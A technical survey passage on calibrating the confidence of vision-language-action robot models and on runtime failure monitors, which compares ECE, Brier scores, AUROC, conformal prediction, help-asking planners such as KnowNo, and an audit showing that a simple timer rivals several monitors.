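Confidence is perfectly calibrated if it equals the frequency of success at every level *c*:

*P*(success | confidence = *c*) = *c*.

If a robot reports 0.8 confidence for a group of attempts, for example, it should succeed in 80% of them. Suppose the kitchen robot carries ten glasses. It reports 0.9 for five of them and delivers four, then reports 0.6 for the other five and delivers two.

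The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the attempts into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For the ten glasses, this gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. For the same glasses, this gives (4 × 0.1² + 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.225. Lower values are better for both measures.

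A serious weakness of ECE is that it can be zero even when the reports don't help anyone decide which glass to watch. If the robot reported 0.6 for every glass, its ECE would be zero, because six of the ten glasses arrive. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than before.

AUROC shows the difference more clearly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure had lower confidence than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. The robot that reports 0.9 or 0.6 scores 0.71, and the one that always reports 0.6 scores 0.5, no better than chance. AUROC measures only discrimination, the ability to tell failures from successes, so halving every confidence value would ruin the calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

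### Where the number comes from

Some VLAs choose movements much as a language model chooses words. OpenVLA describes each movement with seven tokens, one for each dimension of the action, such as the opening of the gripper. It computes a probability for every possible token, and the simplest confidence report is the average probability of the seven it selects. This average measures how strongly the model favours its next movement, not the chance that the whole task will succeed.

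Engineers can also run a model several times and measure how much the proposed actions differ. This works without token probabilities. But Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that disagreement doesn't always mean failure, since there are several good ways to grasp a cup.

The remaining option is a probe, a small separate model that estimates success from the VLA's internal activations. Probes also work for models such as π0 and π0.5, which generate continuous movements and have no token probabilities. However, engineers need recorded attempts with known outcomes to train or calibrate the probes.

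### How calibration changes during a task

Zollo and Zemel (2025) published the first broad study of calibration in VLAs, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They tested OpenVLA and three other token-based models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. Each of its four task suites had ten tasks with 50 starting positions per task, for 500 attempts per suite. With compressed versions of OpenVLA included, there were 22 combinations of model and suite. In most experiments, they measured the model's confidence before the robot's first movement.

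Brier scores were generally better where the robot succeeded more often. ECE followed the same pattern for OpenVLA and MolmoAct, but showed no clear trend for UniVLA and NORA, whose tokens encode movements in compressed form. A model that always reports high confidence becomes better calibrated simply by failing less. Zollo and Zemel compared each model with a constant prediction and found that this effect explained some but not all of the trend. They suspect that compression weakens the link between token probability and success, although four models are too few to isolate the cause.

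In six combinations of OpenVLA version and suite, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or worsened. The late decline occurs perhaps because the model may still assign a high probability to one next movement after the robot has made success impossible, for example by knocking over a bottle. Averaging all the confidence values since the start of the task improved the Brier score but generally worsened ECE.

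The best time for a robot to check its confidence might therefore be when the gripper is near an object but has not yet touched it. Zollo and Zemel illustrate this with a task in which a robot must put a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule stops the robot if it is close to an object and its confidence is unusually low for that point in the task, so the alarm threshold must vary over the episode. In one episode, confidence dropped well before the robot knocked the bottle over, so the rule could have prevented the accident. In another, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp that succeeded. These examples are only illustrations, and they measure progress as a share of the episode's final length, which a robot doesn't know while it is working.

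Zollo and Zemel also tested two remedies that don't change the robot's movements. The first, a prompt ensemble, addresses the model's sensitivity to wording. A language model writes 20 versions of the instruction, the VLA computes a confidence for each, and the robot reports the average but follows the original instruction. ECE fell in five of six settings, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA, and rose slightly for MolmoAct.

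The second remedy builds on Platt scaling, which uses attempts with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts raw confidence *c* into a success probability:

*g*(*c*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*αc* + *β*))).

Zollo and Zemel fitted *α* and *β* separately for each dimension of the action, because ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. For instance, nearly every demonstration includes opening or closing the gripper, while some wrist rotations are rare. They fitted the curves on a fifth of the attempts and tested them on the rest. In some cases, the separate curves reduced ECE by almost 20% compared with a single curve.

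All of these tests were in simulation, mostly on tasks similar to the training data. The results show that token probabilities help predict success, but a company would need to test the same curve in a steamy kitchen before applying it to a robot there.

### Probes and retrained models

Prompt ensembles are slow if the model processes the wordings one after another. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports 713 milliseconds per estimate, longer than the half-second of movement a robot often executes from one chunk. The paper's own method takes 65 milliseconds. Zollo and Zemel expect that parallel hardware could remove most of the extra delay.

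The VLAConf probe estimates how familiar a situation is. Huang and colleagues assign a random string of +1s and −1s to each moment of the successful demonstrations and train a small network to predict the string from the VLA's internal state. If the same situation occurs *n* times with different random strings, the best prediction is their average, whose squared entries average 1/*n*. A large output therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot has tried to lift something. A Platt curve fitted to successful and failed attempts converts the output into a probability.

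On π0.5, averaged over three LIBERO suites, Huang and colleagues obtained these results during execution:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear probe | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

As with the ten glasses, the constant report has the lowest ECE but can't be used to identify any failures. A requirement that set only a maximum ECE would favour it over both probes.

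Huang and colleagues then used low confidence to trigger help from an expert program, which took over for up to four action chunks. With help in 10% of 300 simulated episodes, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Success was 89.7% when a random 9% of episodes got help. But they selected the episodes after seeing each one in full, whereas a working robot has to decide partway through. With help in 30% of episodes, VLAConf's success fell to 92.0%, below the 94.0% reached by calling the expert at a fixed time in 27.3% of episodes.

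The results on a physical arm are less convincing. The robot put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 attempts, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53, and folded a towel in 24 of 48. Huang and colleagues conclude that the confidence signal remained informative. However, reporting each task's overall success rate as the confidence for every attempt would have produced better Brier scores (about 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250) than VLAConf did (0.053, 0.155 and 0.271). This comparison is slightly unfair to VLAConf, because the success rates were known only afterwards. Still, it provides no evidence that VLAConf could tell good attempts from bad ones within a task.

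Huang and colleagues tested VLAConf under simulated changes in lighting, layout and camera position, but refitted the Platt curve with new data for each altered suite. VLAConf performed well after refitting, but the tests do not show how well a curve fitted under one set of conditions works under another.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) retrained OpenVLA so that the model's own token probabilities would separate success from failure, without adding a probe. The training used 11,378 pairs of moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, matched at about the same relative time. It pushed the average confidence at the successful moment at least 0.2 above that at the failed one.

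Godwin tested the trained model on 100 simulated starting positions not used in training. AUROC rose from 0.449, slightly worse than chance, to an average of 0.739 over three training runs. The improvement was almost the same when the token probabilities were summarised the same way before and after training. Three probes on the unmodified model scored between 0.615 and 0.644. CalVLA's advantage over the best of them, a simple linear probe, was 0.096 (95% interval −0.011 to 0.202), so it is unclear whether CalVLA is better.

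Average task success fell from 58% to 55% after retraining, with the three retrained models succeeding in 58, 54 and 53 of the 100 cases. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it could also be a real effect of the method, because changing the token probabilities can change which movement the robot selects. A linear probe avoids this risk because it does not change the controller, so it seems the safer choice until there is clearer evidence that retraining separates successes from failures better. Godwin did not test calibration, alarms or physical robots.

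### A guarantee from past cases

None of these methods guarantees that a reported 90% means 90%. Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. Instead of correcting the confidence number, it produces a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure. For a robot that must choose among possible actions, with 100 past cases and a 10% error target, it works as follows:

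1. Collect 100 calibration cases that the model did not train on, and have a person mark the right action in each.
2. For each case, calculate a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. A high score means that the model gave the right action little confidence.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position ⌈(100 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91. The 91st smallest score is the threshold.
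4. In a new case, keep every action whose score would not exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every action with a confidence of at least 0.2.

If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its right action is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 101 among all 101 scores, as *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains. The set contains the right action if that rank is 91 or lower, which has a probability of 91/101, or 90.1%. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a poor model produces large sets that contain many wrong actions.

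The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration cases as well as new cases. With one fixed set of 100 calibration cases, the long-run rate usually lies between about 84% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which narrows the range to roughly 88% to 92%.

The guarantee is also an average over easy and hard situations. If a tenth of a robot's orders come in the evening, the sets could reach 90% by containing the right action for every daytime order and no evening order. Engineers can calibrate separately for known groups, such as day and evening orders, but no method can guarantee 90% for every possible situation without further assumptions.

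The hardest condition to meet is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If the robot moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar utensils, the new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank, so the 90% figure is no longer justified. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds to detect a two-armed robot's failures, warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behaviour can have the same effect. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a more cautious form of conformal prediction that allows for a difference between the data and the real environment. They report safe planning under several kinds of change, but only in a simulator.

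### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which applies this procedure to a robot's choice of plan. For example, a person might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. Conformal prediction then narrows the list. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

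In a task with several steps, each choice affects what the robot encounters next, so the steps are not independent cases. Ren and colleagues therefore treated the whole sequence as one case and used the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step. They used 400 calibration cases and made the threshold strict enough to meet the target with 99% probability for that particular calibration set.

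In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo chose an acceptable plan in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly, that its arm can carry out the plan and that the person answers correctly. The robot asked for help in 67% of cases, compared with 81% for a simpler method with the same plan success. When it never asked, it completed 51% of the tasks. In a test without the robot, KnowNo still met the planning target with GPT-3.5, which is biased towards certain answer letters, but the help rate rose to 86%.

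The main criticism of KnowNo soon became that it asked questions too often. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) reported that KnowNo asked an unnecessary question in 51.3% of cases with clear instructions. When it did not ask, it was wrong or overconfident 35.3% of the time, even though its overall success rate of 84.5% was close to the 85% target. An overall success rate near the target can therefore hide a high error rate in the cases where the robot acts without asking.

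Liang and colleagues had the language model explain which options made sense, using similar past examples, before calculating its confidence. This reduced unnecessary questions to 6.4% and errors made without asking for help to 21.6%. Letting the model choose the options directly, without conformal prediction, led to no unnecessary questions and 3.8% errors, but came with no guarantee. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead trains the planner to produce sets with a single option more often, which also reduces requests for help and so is useful when one person handles the requests from a whole fleet.

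Later work also addressed whether the robot can carry out its plan. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the earlier planner SayCan combined a language model's score for an action with an estimate of whether the action would likely succeed in the current situation. Yuan and colleagues include physical ability in the conformal procedure. Their system samples ten possible movement sequences, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A second model chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If several outcomes remain plausible, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to correct its movements and learns from the correction.

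This approach met its 85% target in simulation and on a real arm, with 80 calibration cases and 40 test cases. In a task with a cup, people had to intervene during 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person decided when to step in and 16% when disagreement between several models triggered the request. However, Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step, which favours their method. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are accurate, which makes the prediction, rather than the arm, the weak point.

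*CovNav* (2026) uses the same principle without asking a person for help. If several options remain plausible, a navigating robot switches from a quick answer to slower reasoning. This could reduce the number of questions a robot asks, but it can't work out which bowl the person meant just by reasoning for longer.

### Confident reports from a blocked view

A confidence number can be high because the sensors have missed the problem. *PIER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with nine images from a robot's camera. An image model searched them for objects, and a simple rule used its output to decide whether the robot could continue. The rule was right for all six clear or partly blocked views and wrong for all three severely blocked ones. The model's highest confidence in each severely blocked view was between 0.926 and 0.938, while for one clear view it was only 0.898. Li and colleagues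 no longer have the raw outputs, and they treat the nine images as motivation for their work rather than proof.

PIER is an evidence gate, a program that decides whether the current measurements justify the next action. In its full version, the robot may proceed only if all of these conditions hold:

- visual confidence is at least 0.70;
- the score for contact with the object is at least 0.65;
- the score for slipping is at most 0.35;
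- no sensor reports an overload.

A missing touch reading counts as a failed check. After a failed check, the robot may look again once per stage of the task, and then it must stop. An overload always stops the robot immediately. The gate also records which measurements it used and why it allowed or refused the action, which could help an investigator.

Li and colleagues first tested the program on 1,600 combinations of scores, missing readings, overloads, retry counts and operating modes, and it broke none of its rules. The test provides no evidence that the rules are good. A few lines of ordinary yes-or-no logic made the same decisions as the program when the robot did not get a second look.

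The more informative test used 1,200 synthetic traces, each with two simulated readings of an unchanging situation. There were 240 traces for each of five conditions. The robot should proceed in 120 of them and should not in the other 120, because it had no contact with the object or the object was slipping. Each cell below gives the number of unsafe situations allowed, then the number of safe ones refused.

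| Measurements | Vision only | Vision and touch | With a second look | With a second look and a 100 ms age limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 120 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy scores | 97 / 31 | 5 / 57 | 7 / 18 | 7 / 18 |
| Missing touch readings | 120 / 0 | 0 / 42 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 18 |
| Reassuring but 500 ms old | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 0 / 120 |
| Recent but falsely reassuring | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 |

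Touch sensors helped a great deal when their scores were reliable, because a camera score can't show whether an object is slipping. A second look greatly reduced unnecessary refusals, but when scores were noisy, it also raised the number of unsafe situations allowed from five to seven by giving them another chance to pass.

A threshold checks only whether a score is high enough, so it accepts scores that are old or falsely reassuring. A visual confidence of 0.95 passes a threshold of 0.70 even if the image is half a second old or the model has misinterpreted it. An age limit can block old scores, but it can't detect a recent score that is wrong. It can also block safe actions. A limit of 100 milliseconds blocked every situation with old data, safe or unsafe, and would reject most movements in the earlier π0 example because they rely on older images.

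Li and colleagues chose all these errors themselves, so the counts don't measure how often such errors occur on real robots. But the failures result from how the gate works and would occur with any threshold below the false scores. A blocked view needs a different remedy, such as the second camera position discussed earlier or a separate check of how much of the work area the robot can see. Sensors that report confidence in their own measurements, as in IEC TS 62998-1, could provide part of that check.

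### What a confidence report may be used for

A confidence report that discriminates well can help people decide where to look, even if it is poorly calibrated. If a cook has time to watch one delivery in ten, the robot can ask the cook to watch the one with the lowest reported confidence.

A robot needs calibrated confidence to decide whether to ask a question before acting. Suppose that a broken glass takes ten minutes to clean up, that a question takes 30 seconds of the cook's time, and that the answer prevents the accident. The robot should then ask whenever its chance of success is below 95%, because a 5% risk of a ten-minute cleanup averages 30 seconds. If it reports 0.95 but succeeds only 75% of the time, acting without asking leads to an average of two and a half minutes of cleaning, five times as long as the question takes.

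For serious injuries, the same calculation requires a certainty that nobody can verify with these methods. If scalding a person counts as 10,000 times worse than an interruption, the risk has to be below one in 10,000. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent attempts without an accident, under the conditions in which the robot will work, whereas a LIBERO suite has 500 simulated attempts.

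A robot should therefore be able to slow down, look again, ask or hand over control when its confidence is low, but it should never relax its limits on speed, force or distance from people because its confidence is high. This reduces the harm an overconfident robot can do, because at worst it loses the extra caution and the limits still apply. The robot may stop more often than it needs to, but that is acceptable in most kitchens.

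A confidence value of 0.9 could refer to the next movement, the choice of bowl or the completion of the whole task, and the experiments show that these can differ widely. A useful requirement would therefore make manufacturers specify which event the number predicts, the tasks and conditions in which they calibrated it, and how old the underlying measurements may be. It should also require a measure of discrimination alongside ECE, and recalibration after a change of model, sensors or workplace.

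## Tests of alarms that predict failure

A grasp that looked secure can slip while the arm is moving, so a robot also needs a runtime monitor that works during the movement. Most recent monitors are trained on recorded episodes. They compute a failure score at every step and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. On standard benchmarks, the better ones catch most failures and raise no alarm in most successful episodes. But an audit published in November 2026 found that a timer that uses no sensor data often scores as well or better, because failed episodes tend to last longer than successful ones.

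### What the monitors measure

Successive action chunks overlap, because a robot usually executes only the start of a chunk before the model issues the next one. Sentinel, a monitor that Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the overlapping parts. If the old chunk would have moved the gripper to the left of a cup and the new one moves it to the right, the model may have lost control of the task. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, give a simple version of this measure. Suppose that each chunk contains *H* movements and the robot executes the first *K*. The inconsistency at step *t* is then

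*c*(*t*) = (1/*M*) Σ ‖*a*(*t* − 1, *K* + *j*) − *a*(*t*, *j*)‖,

where *a*(*t*, *j*) is movement *j* of the chunk issued at step *t*, and the sum runs over the *M* movements that both chunks cover and the robot is about to execute. The VLA π0 predicts 50 movements and executes five in these tests, so *M* is 5.

Sentinel's measure, STAC, samples several chunks at each step and compares them, which takes more computing time. It can also miss failures in which the chunks agree closely. Ma and colleagues found that π0 often failed this way, repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. Sentinel therefore needs its other component, a vision-language model that uses camera images to assess whether the task is progressing.

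FIPER (Römer and colleagues, 2025) combines measures of how unfamiliar the camera's view is and how uncertain the model is about what to do. It measures unfamiliarity with a small network trained to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on images from successful episodes. The small network's errors tend to be larger on images unlike the ones it was trained on. Uncertainty is high when the model proposes very different chunks of actions for the same situation.

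SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe, like some of the confidence reports described earlier, to estimate at each step the risk that the episode will fail. The probe is trained on successful and failed episodes, but every moment of a failed episode counts as a failure, even the first seconds, when the robot may still have been acting correctly.

A progress probe needs no failed episodes for training. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fit a linear function to the internal state of π0.5 that estimates *r*, the share of the task still to be done. The failure score compares this estimate with the share that should remain after *t* seconds if successful episodes last *m* seconds on average:

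score = *r* − (1 − *t*/*m*).

If carrying a glass usually takes 20 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the gripper keeps missing the glass and the probe still estimates that 0.6 of the task remains, the score is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. Ten seconds later, the expected remainder is −0.25, so the same estimate gives a score of 0.85. The score therefore rises while the robot is stuck, even if the camera image doesn't change.

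All these monitors are based on the present situation or the model's own signals. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what a proposed chunk will lead to. One network condenses the camera image into a short list of numbers and estimates the current risk from them. A second network uses these numbers and the proposed chunk to predict what the numbers will be after the robot has moved. The monitor estimates the risk of this predicted state and raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk is too high. To check that the predictor used the chunk, Liu and colleagues swapped the chunk for one from another episode of the same task. The predictor's time-weighted accuracy, a measure explained below, fell from 0.683 to 0.618.

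### A threshold that changes during the episode

A fixed threshold works poorly because scores vary even when all goes well. They may rise during every grasp, for example, and fall once the robot has lifted the object. Many monitors therefore use a threshold that changes with time, which engineers set from successful episodes by a form of conformal prediction. With a limit of 10% on false alarms, the procedure could run as follows:

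1. Run the monitor on a group of successful episodes and calculate the average score at each step.
2. Run it on another 19 successful episodes, and note the furthest that each one's score ever rises above that average.
3. Sort these 19 values and take the one at position ⌈(19 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 18.
4. Add this value to the average score at each step. The result is the threshold.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the added margin also varies over time. A new successful episode from the same conditions has at most a 10% chance of ever crossing the threshold. The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

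### How researchers score alarms

Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm and the share of successful episodes in which it does not. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0.5, however rare failures are. AUROC, also used in the confidence tests, needs no threshold. Here it measures how often a failed episode gets a higher failure score than a successful one.

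Neither measure accounts for how early an alarm comes. Time-weighted accuracy does, by counting a caught failure for less the later the alarm comes. Suppose a monitor catches eight of ten failures, each halfway through the time allowed, and raises one false alarm in ten successful episodes. Its balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. Its time-weighted accuracy is (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65, because each caught failure counts as half.

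Liu and colleagues compared monitors on π0 in LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and on π0.5 in eight tasks from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. They averaged results over five threshold settings with nominal error levels from 5% to 25%. The table shows approximately how many failures each monitor caught and how often it raised a false alarm, calculated from their published figures. Detection time is the fraction of a failed episode that had passed at the first alarm, and a missed failure counts as 1.

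| Policy and monitor | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Detection time | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, STAC | 94% | 79% | 0.24 | 0.490 |
| π0, FIPER | 85% | 12% | 0.52 | 0.683 |
| π0, SAFE | 84% | 11% | 0.38 | 0.758 |
| π0, ReAP | 78% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.780 |
| π0.5, STAC | 75% | 64% | 0.35 | 0.507 |
| π0.5, FIPER | 85% | 22% | 0.49 | 0.645 |
| π0.5, SAFE | 55% | 22% | 0.61 | 0.589 |
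| π0.5, ReAP | 86% | 29% | 0.31 | 0.701 |

STAC's apparent speed comes largely from raising an alarm in most episodes, whether they succeed or fail. ReAP had the highest time-weighted accuracy in these two settings and in two others. On π0, it raised very few false alarms but missed more failures than SAFE did. On π0.5, it caught failures early but interrupted more than a quarter of successful episodes. One likely reason is that each of its two parts has its own threshold, so their false alarms can add up.

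On a physical robot, ReAP had the highest time-weighted accuracy for stacking plates (0.818) and picking up cubes (0.718), but SAFE scored slightly higher for folding cloth (0.624 against 0.603). ReAP's predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to each call to the VLA, which takes 67 milliseconds alone. With STAC, each call takes 224 milliseconds in total.

Progress probes are much faster, taking 0.026 milliseconds, and came close to SAFE in simulation. Over 600 episodes of six tasks, their AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.930 for SAFE, which was also trained on failures. But their alarms came late. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, they caught 19% of failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end. On average, their alarms came 60% of the way into a failed episode.

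Bhardwaj and colleagues used a physical robot arm to measure how well the probe separated good moments from bad ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26, far worse than chance, for pouring coffee beans. In another test, where the probe had not been trained on the task it monitored, its AUROC for pouring coffee beans was 0.84. Each task had only 20 episodes, so single results are unreliable.

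### When a failure begins

An alarm predicts a failure only if it comes before the robot goes wrong. One that sounds 60% of the way into an episode is useless if the robot dropped a glass at the start. Ma and colleagues therefore reviewed 1,500 simulated episodes frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from its task. They also marked recoveries, since some robots went wrong and still succeeded.

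The FailureSpot monitor first learns from rough signs of trouble in the action chunks, such as inconsistency and very small or very large movements. It then trains on hand-made labels for the few episodes it is most uncertain about. On π0 tasks it had not trained on, its AUROC for individual moments was 0.905, compared with 0.766 for the best version of SAFE. It needed the hand-made labels, since the rough signs alone gave 0.307. On OpenVLA, which issues one movement at a time and so has no overlapping chunks, FailureSpot scored 0.665 and SAFE 0.677.

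At the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, FailureSpot's average alarm time was earlier than the average time at which failure began. Some alarms may still have come after their own failures began, because very early alarms in other episodes could offset them in the average.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, counting an alarm as early only if it comes no later than the failure in the same episode. Gemini, an AI model, marked the failure times in 3,180 simulated and real episodes, at a cost of about a cent per failed episode. The paper's probe, VLA-TuG, trains only on the part of a failed episode before the failure, so that it learns the signs that precede a failure rather than its aftermath.

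Each monitor's score was the area under the curve of its share of early detections against its false-alarm rate, measured up to a false-alarm rate of 40% and scaled to a maximum of 100. A monitor that raised alarms at random would score at most 20.

| What was new in the unseen tasks | VLA-TuG, seen tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
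| Combinations of familiar elements | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| A complete skill, such as pushing a button | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| One task on a physical robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

Training on the time before the failure helped most when the skill was new. But both monitors were much worse at predicting failures on unfamiliar tasks, and on a new task with a physical robot they were only slightly better than random alarms. A canteen robot learning to open a new kind of jar would be in a roughly similar situation.

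### Guarantees under changed conditions

Thresholds also become unreliable when the task changes. Across 14 runs, Podolinsky and colleagues found that a common conformal threshold kept false alarms below the chosen limit in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks, depending on the limit, and in at most 21% on new ones. Their own procedure sets targets for both false alarms and early detections, and returns no threshold if the calibration data cannot support both. It returned no threshold in four to seven of the 14 runs. When it did return one, both targets held in every run on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of runs and the detection target in 57% to 90%. Returning no threshold is useful because a manufacturer then learns before delivery that its monitor isn't good enough.

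Targets for both kinds of error also make it possible to calculate what an alarm means. If a share *π* of episodes fails, the monitor catches at least a share *β* of failures, and the false-alarm rate is at most *α*, then the probability that an alarm is correct is at least

*πβ*/(*πβ* + (1 − *π*)*α*).

In these experiments, the bound was between 58% and 71%, partly because the robots failed often. If the kitchen robot failed on only 5% of its errands, and its monitor caught 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 15%, the probability that an alarm was correct would be 0.04/(0.04 + 0.1425), or 22%. Almost four in five alarms would interrupt an errand that was going well, so a robot that fails less often needs a monitor with a much lower false-alarm rate.

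*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tried to prepare SAFE for changed conditions. It reran the VLA with distracting objects, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions, and used the new episodes both to train the probe and to set its threshold. It then tested the probe under stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

Preparing a monitor for variation clearly helps, since SAFECAST did better than SAFE in all four settings tested, two simulated and two with a physical arm. The measure was F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With π0 on the physical arm, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, but a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because π0 failed in more than half of its episodes. With π0-FAST, a variant that outputs each chunk as a small number of tokens,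 also on the physical arm, SAFE scored 0.75, SAFECAST 0.81 and a constant alarm 0.77.

### A clock that predicts failure

In most of these experiments, an episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed episode runs until time is up. If every success takes less than 20 seconds and every failure lasts 60, a timer that goes off at 20 seconds will flag every failure and no successes. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the monitors' success such a timer could match. The timer's only score was the number of steps so far, and it followed the same calibration and alarm rules as each monitor being audited. Li also led the work on PIER, the evidence gate described earlier.

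They first reran FIPER's official code on its five published tasks, two of which had only 20 test episodes. The last column below covers only episodes still running after a quarter of the longest episode's duration. At that point, the clock gives every episode the same score, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted accuracy, FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy, clock | Balanced accuracy at a quarter, FIPER |
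|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 | Too few episodes |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest on PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target and every failure ran to the limit of 38 steps. Both methods caught nearly all PushT failures, but FIPER raised a false alarm in 56% of successful episodes and the clock in 6%. FIPER's problem on this task was therefore mostly false alarms rather than late ones. Among PushT episodes still running at a quarter, half or three quarters of the time limit, FIPER predicted failure no better than chance.

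Episode lengths alone determine the best score a clock can achieve. A clock that goes off at step *τ* catches the failures that last longer than *τ* and raises no false alarm on successes that have ended by then. Its balanced accuracy is at most ½(1 + *D*), where *D* is the largest gap, at any step, between the shares of successes and failures that have ended. If 95% of successes but only 5% of failures have ended after 30 seconds, *D* is 0.9 and a clock can reach 0.95. Li and colleagues found that the maximum score was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of episodes from FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE. In the other four, most successful episodes also ran to the time limit.

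Sentinel's results show the same pattern. In its test with a physical robot pushing a chair, all ten successes ended within 24 steps and all ten failures lasted at least 40. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for versions of STAC. GPT-4o reached 0.95 by judging camera images, but with only 20 episodes this lead could easily be due to chance.

SAFE already addresses this problem by scoring each task only up to the length of its shortest episode. On SAFE's simulated episodes, this lowers the clock's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.59. The clock keeps a small advantage when results are combined across tasks, because tasks differ in length and failure rate. Li and colleagues did not rerun SAFE's trained probes, so their audit supports SAFE's scoring method but doesn't measure how well the probes predict failure.

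To isolate the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new simulated episodes with GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, and scored them in two ways that differed only in when successful episodes ended. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every episode counted for its full fixed length, and 0.965 (95% interval 0.946 to 0.981) when successful episodes ended at the moment of success. They acknowledge that this result almost follows from the set-up, since every failure ran to the time limit. It confirms that the rule for ending episodes can create a high score, but not how much of any other monitor's score comes from that rule.

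### What vision added

A monitor may use information other than elapsed time even if a clock scores just as well. In the GR00T episodes, a measure of how unfamiliar the camera image looked still had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.76 among episodes running at the same moment, so the images held information beyond elapsed time. However, the robot's joint positions and recent movements might provide the same information without a camera.

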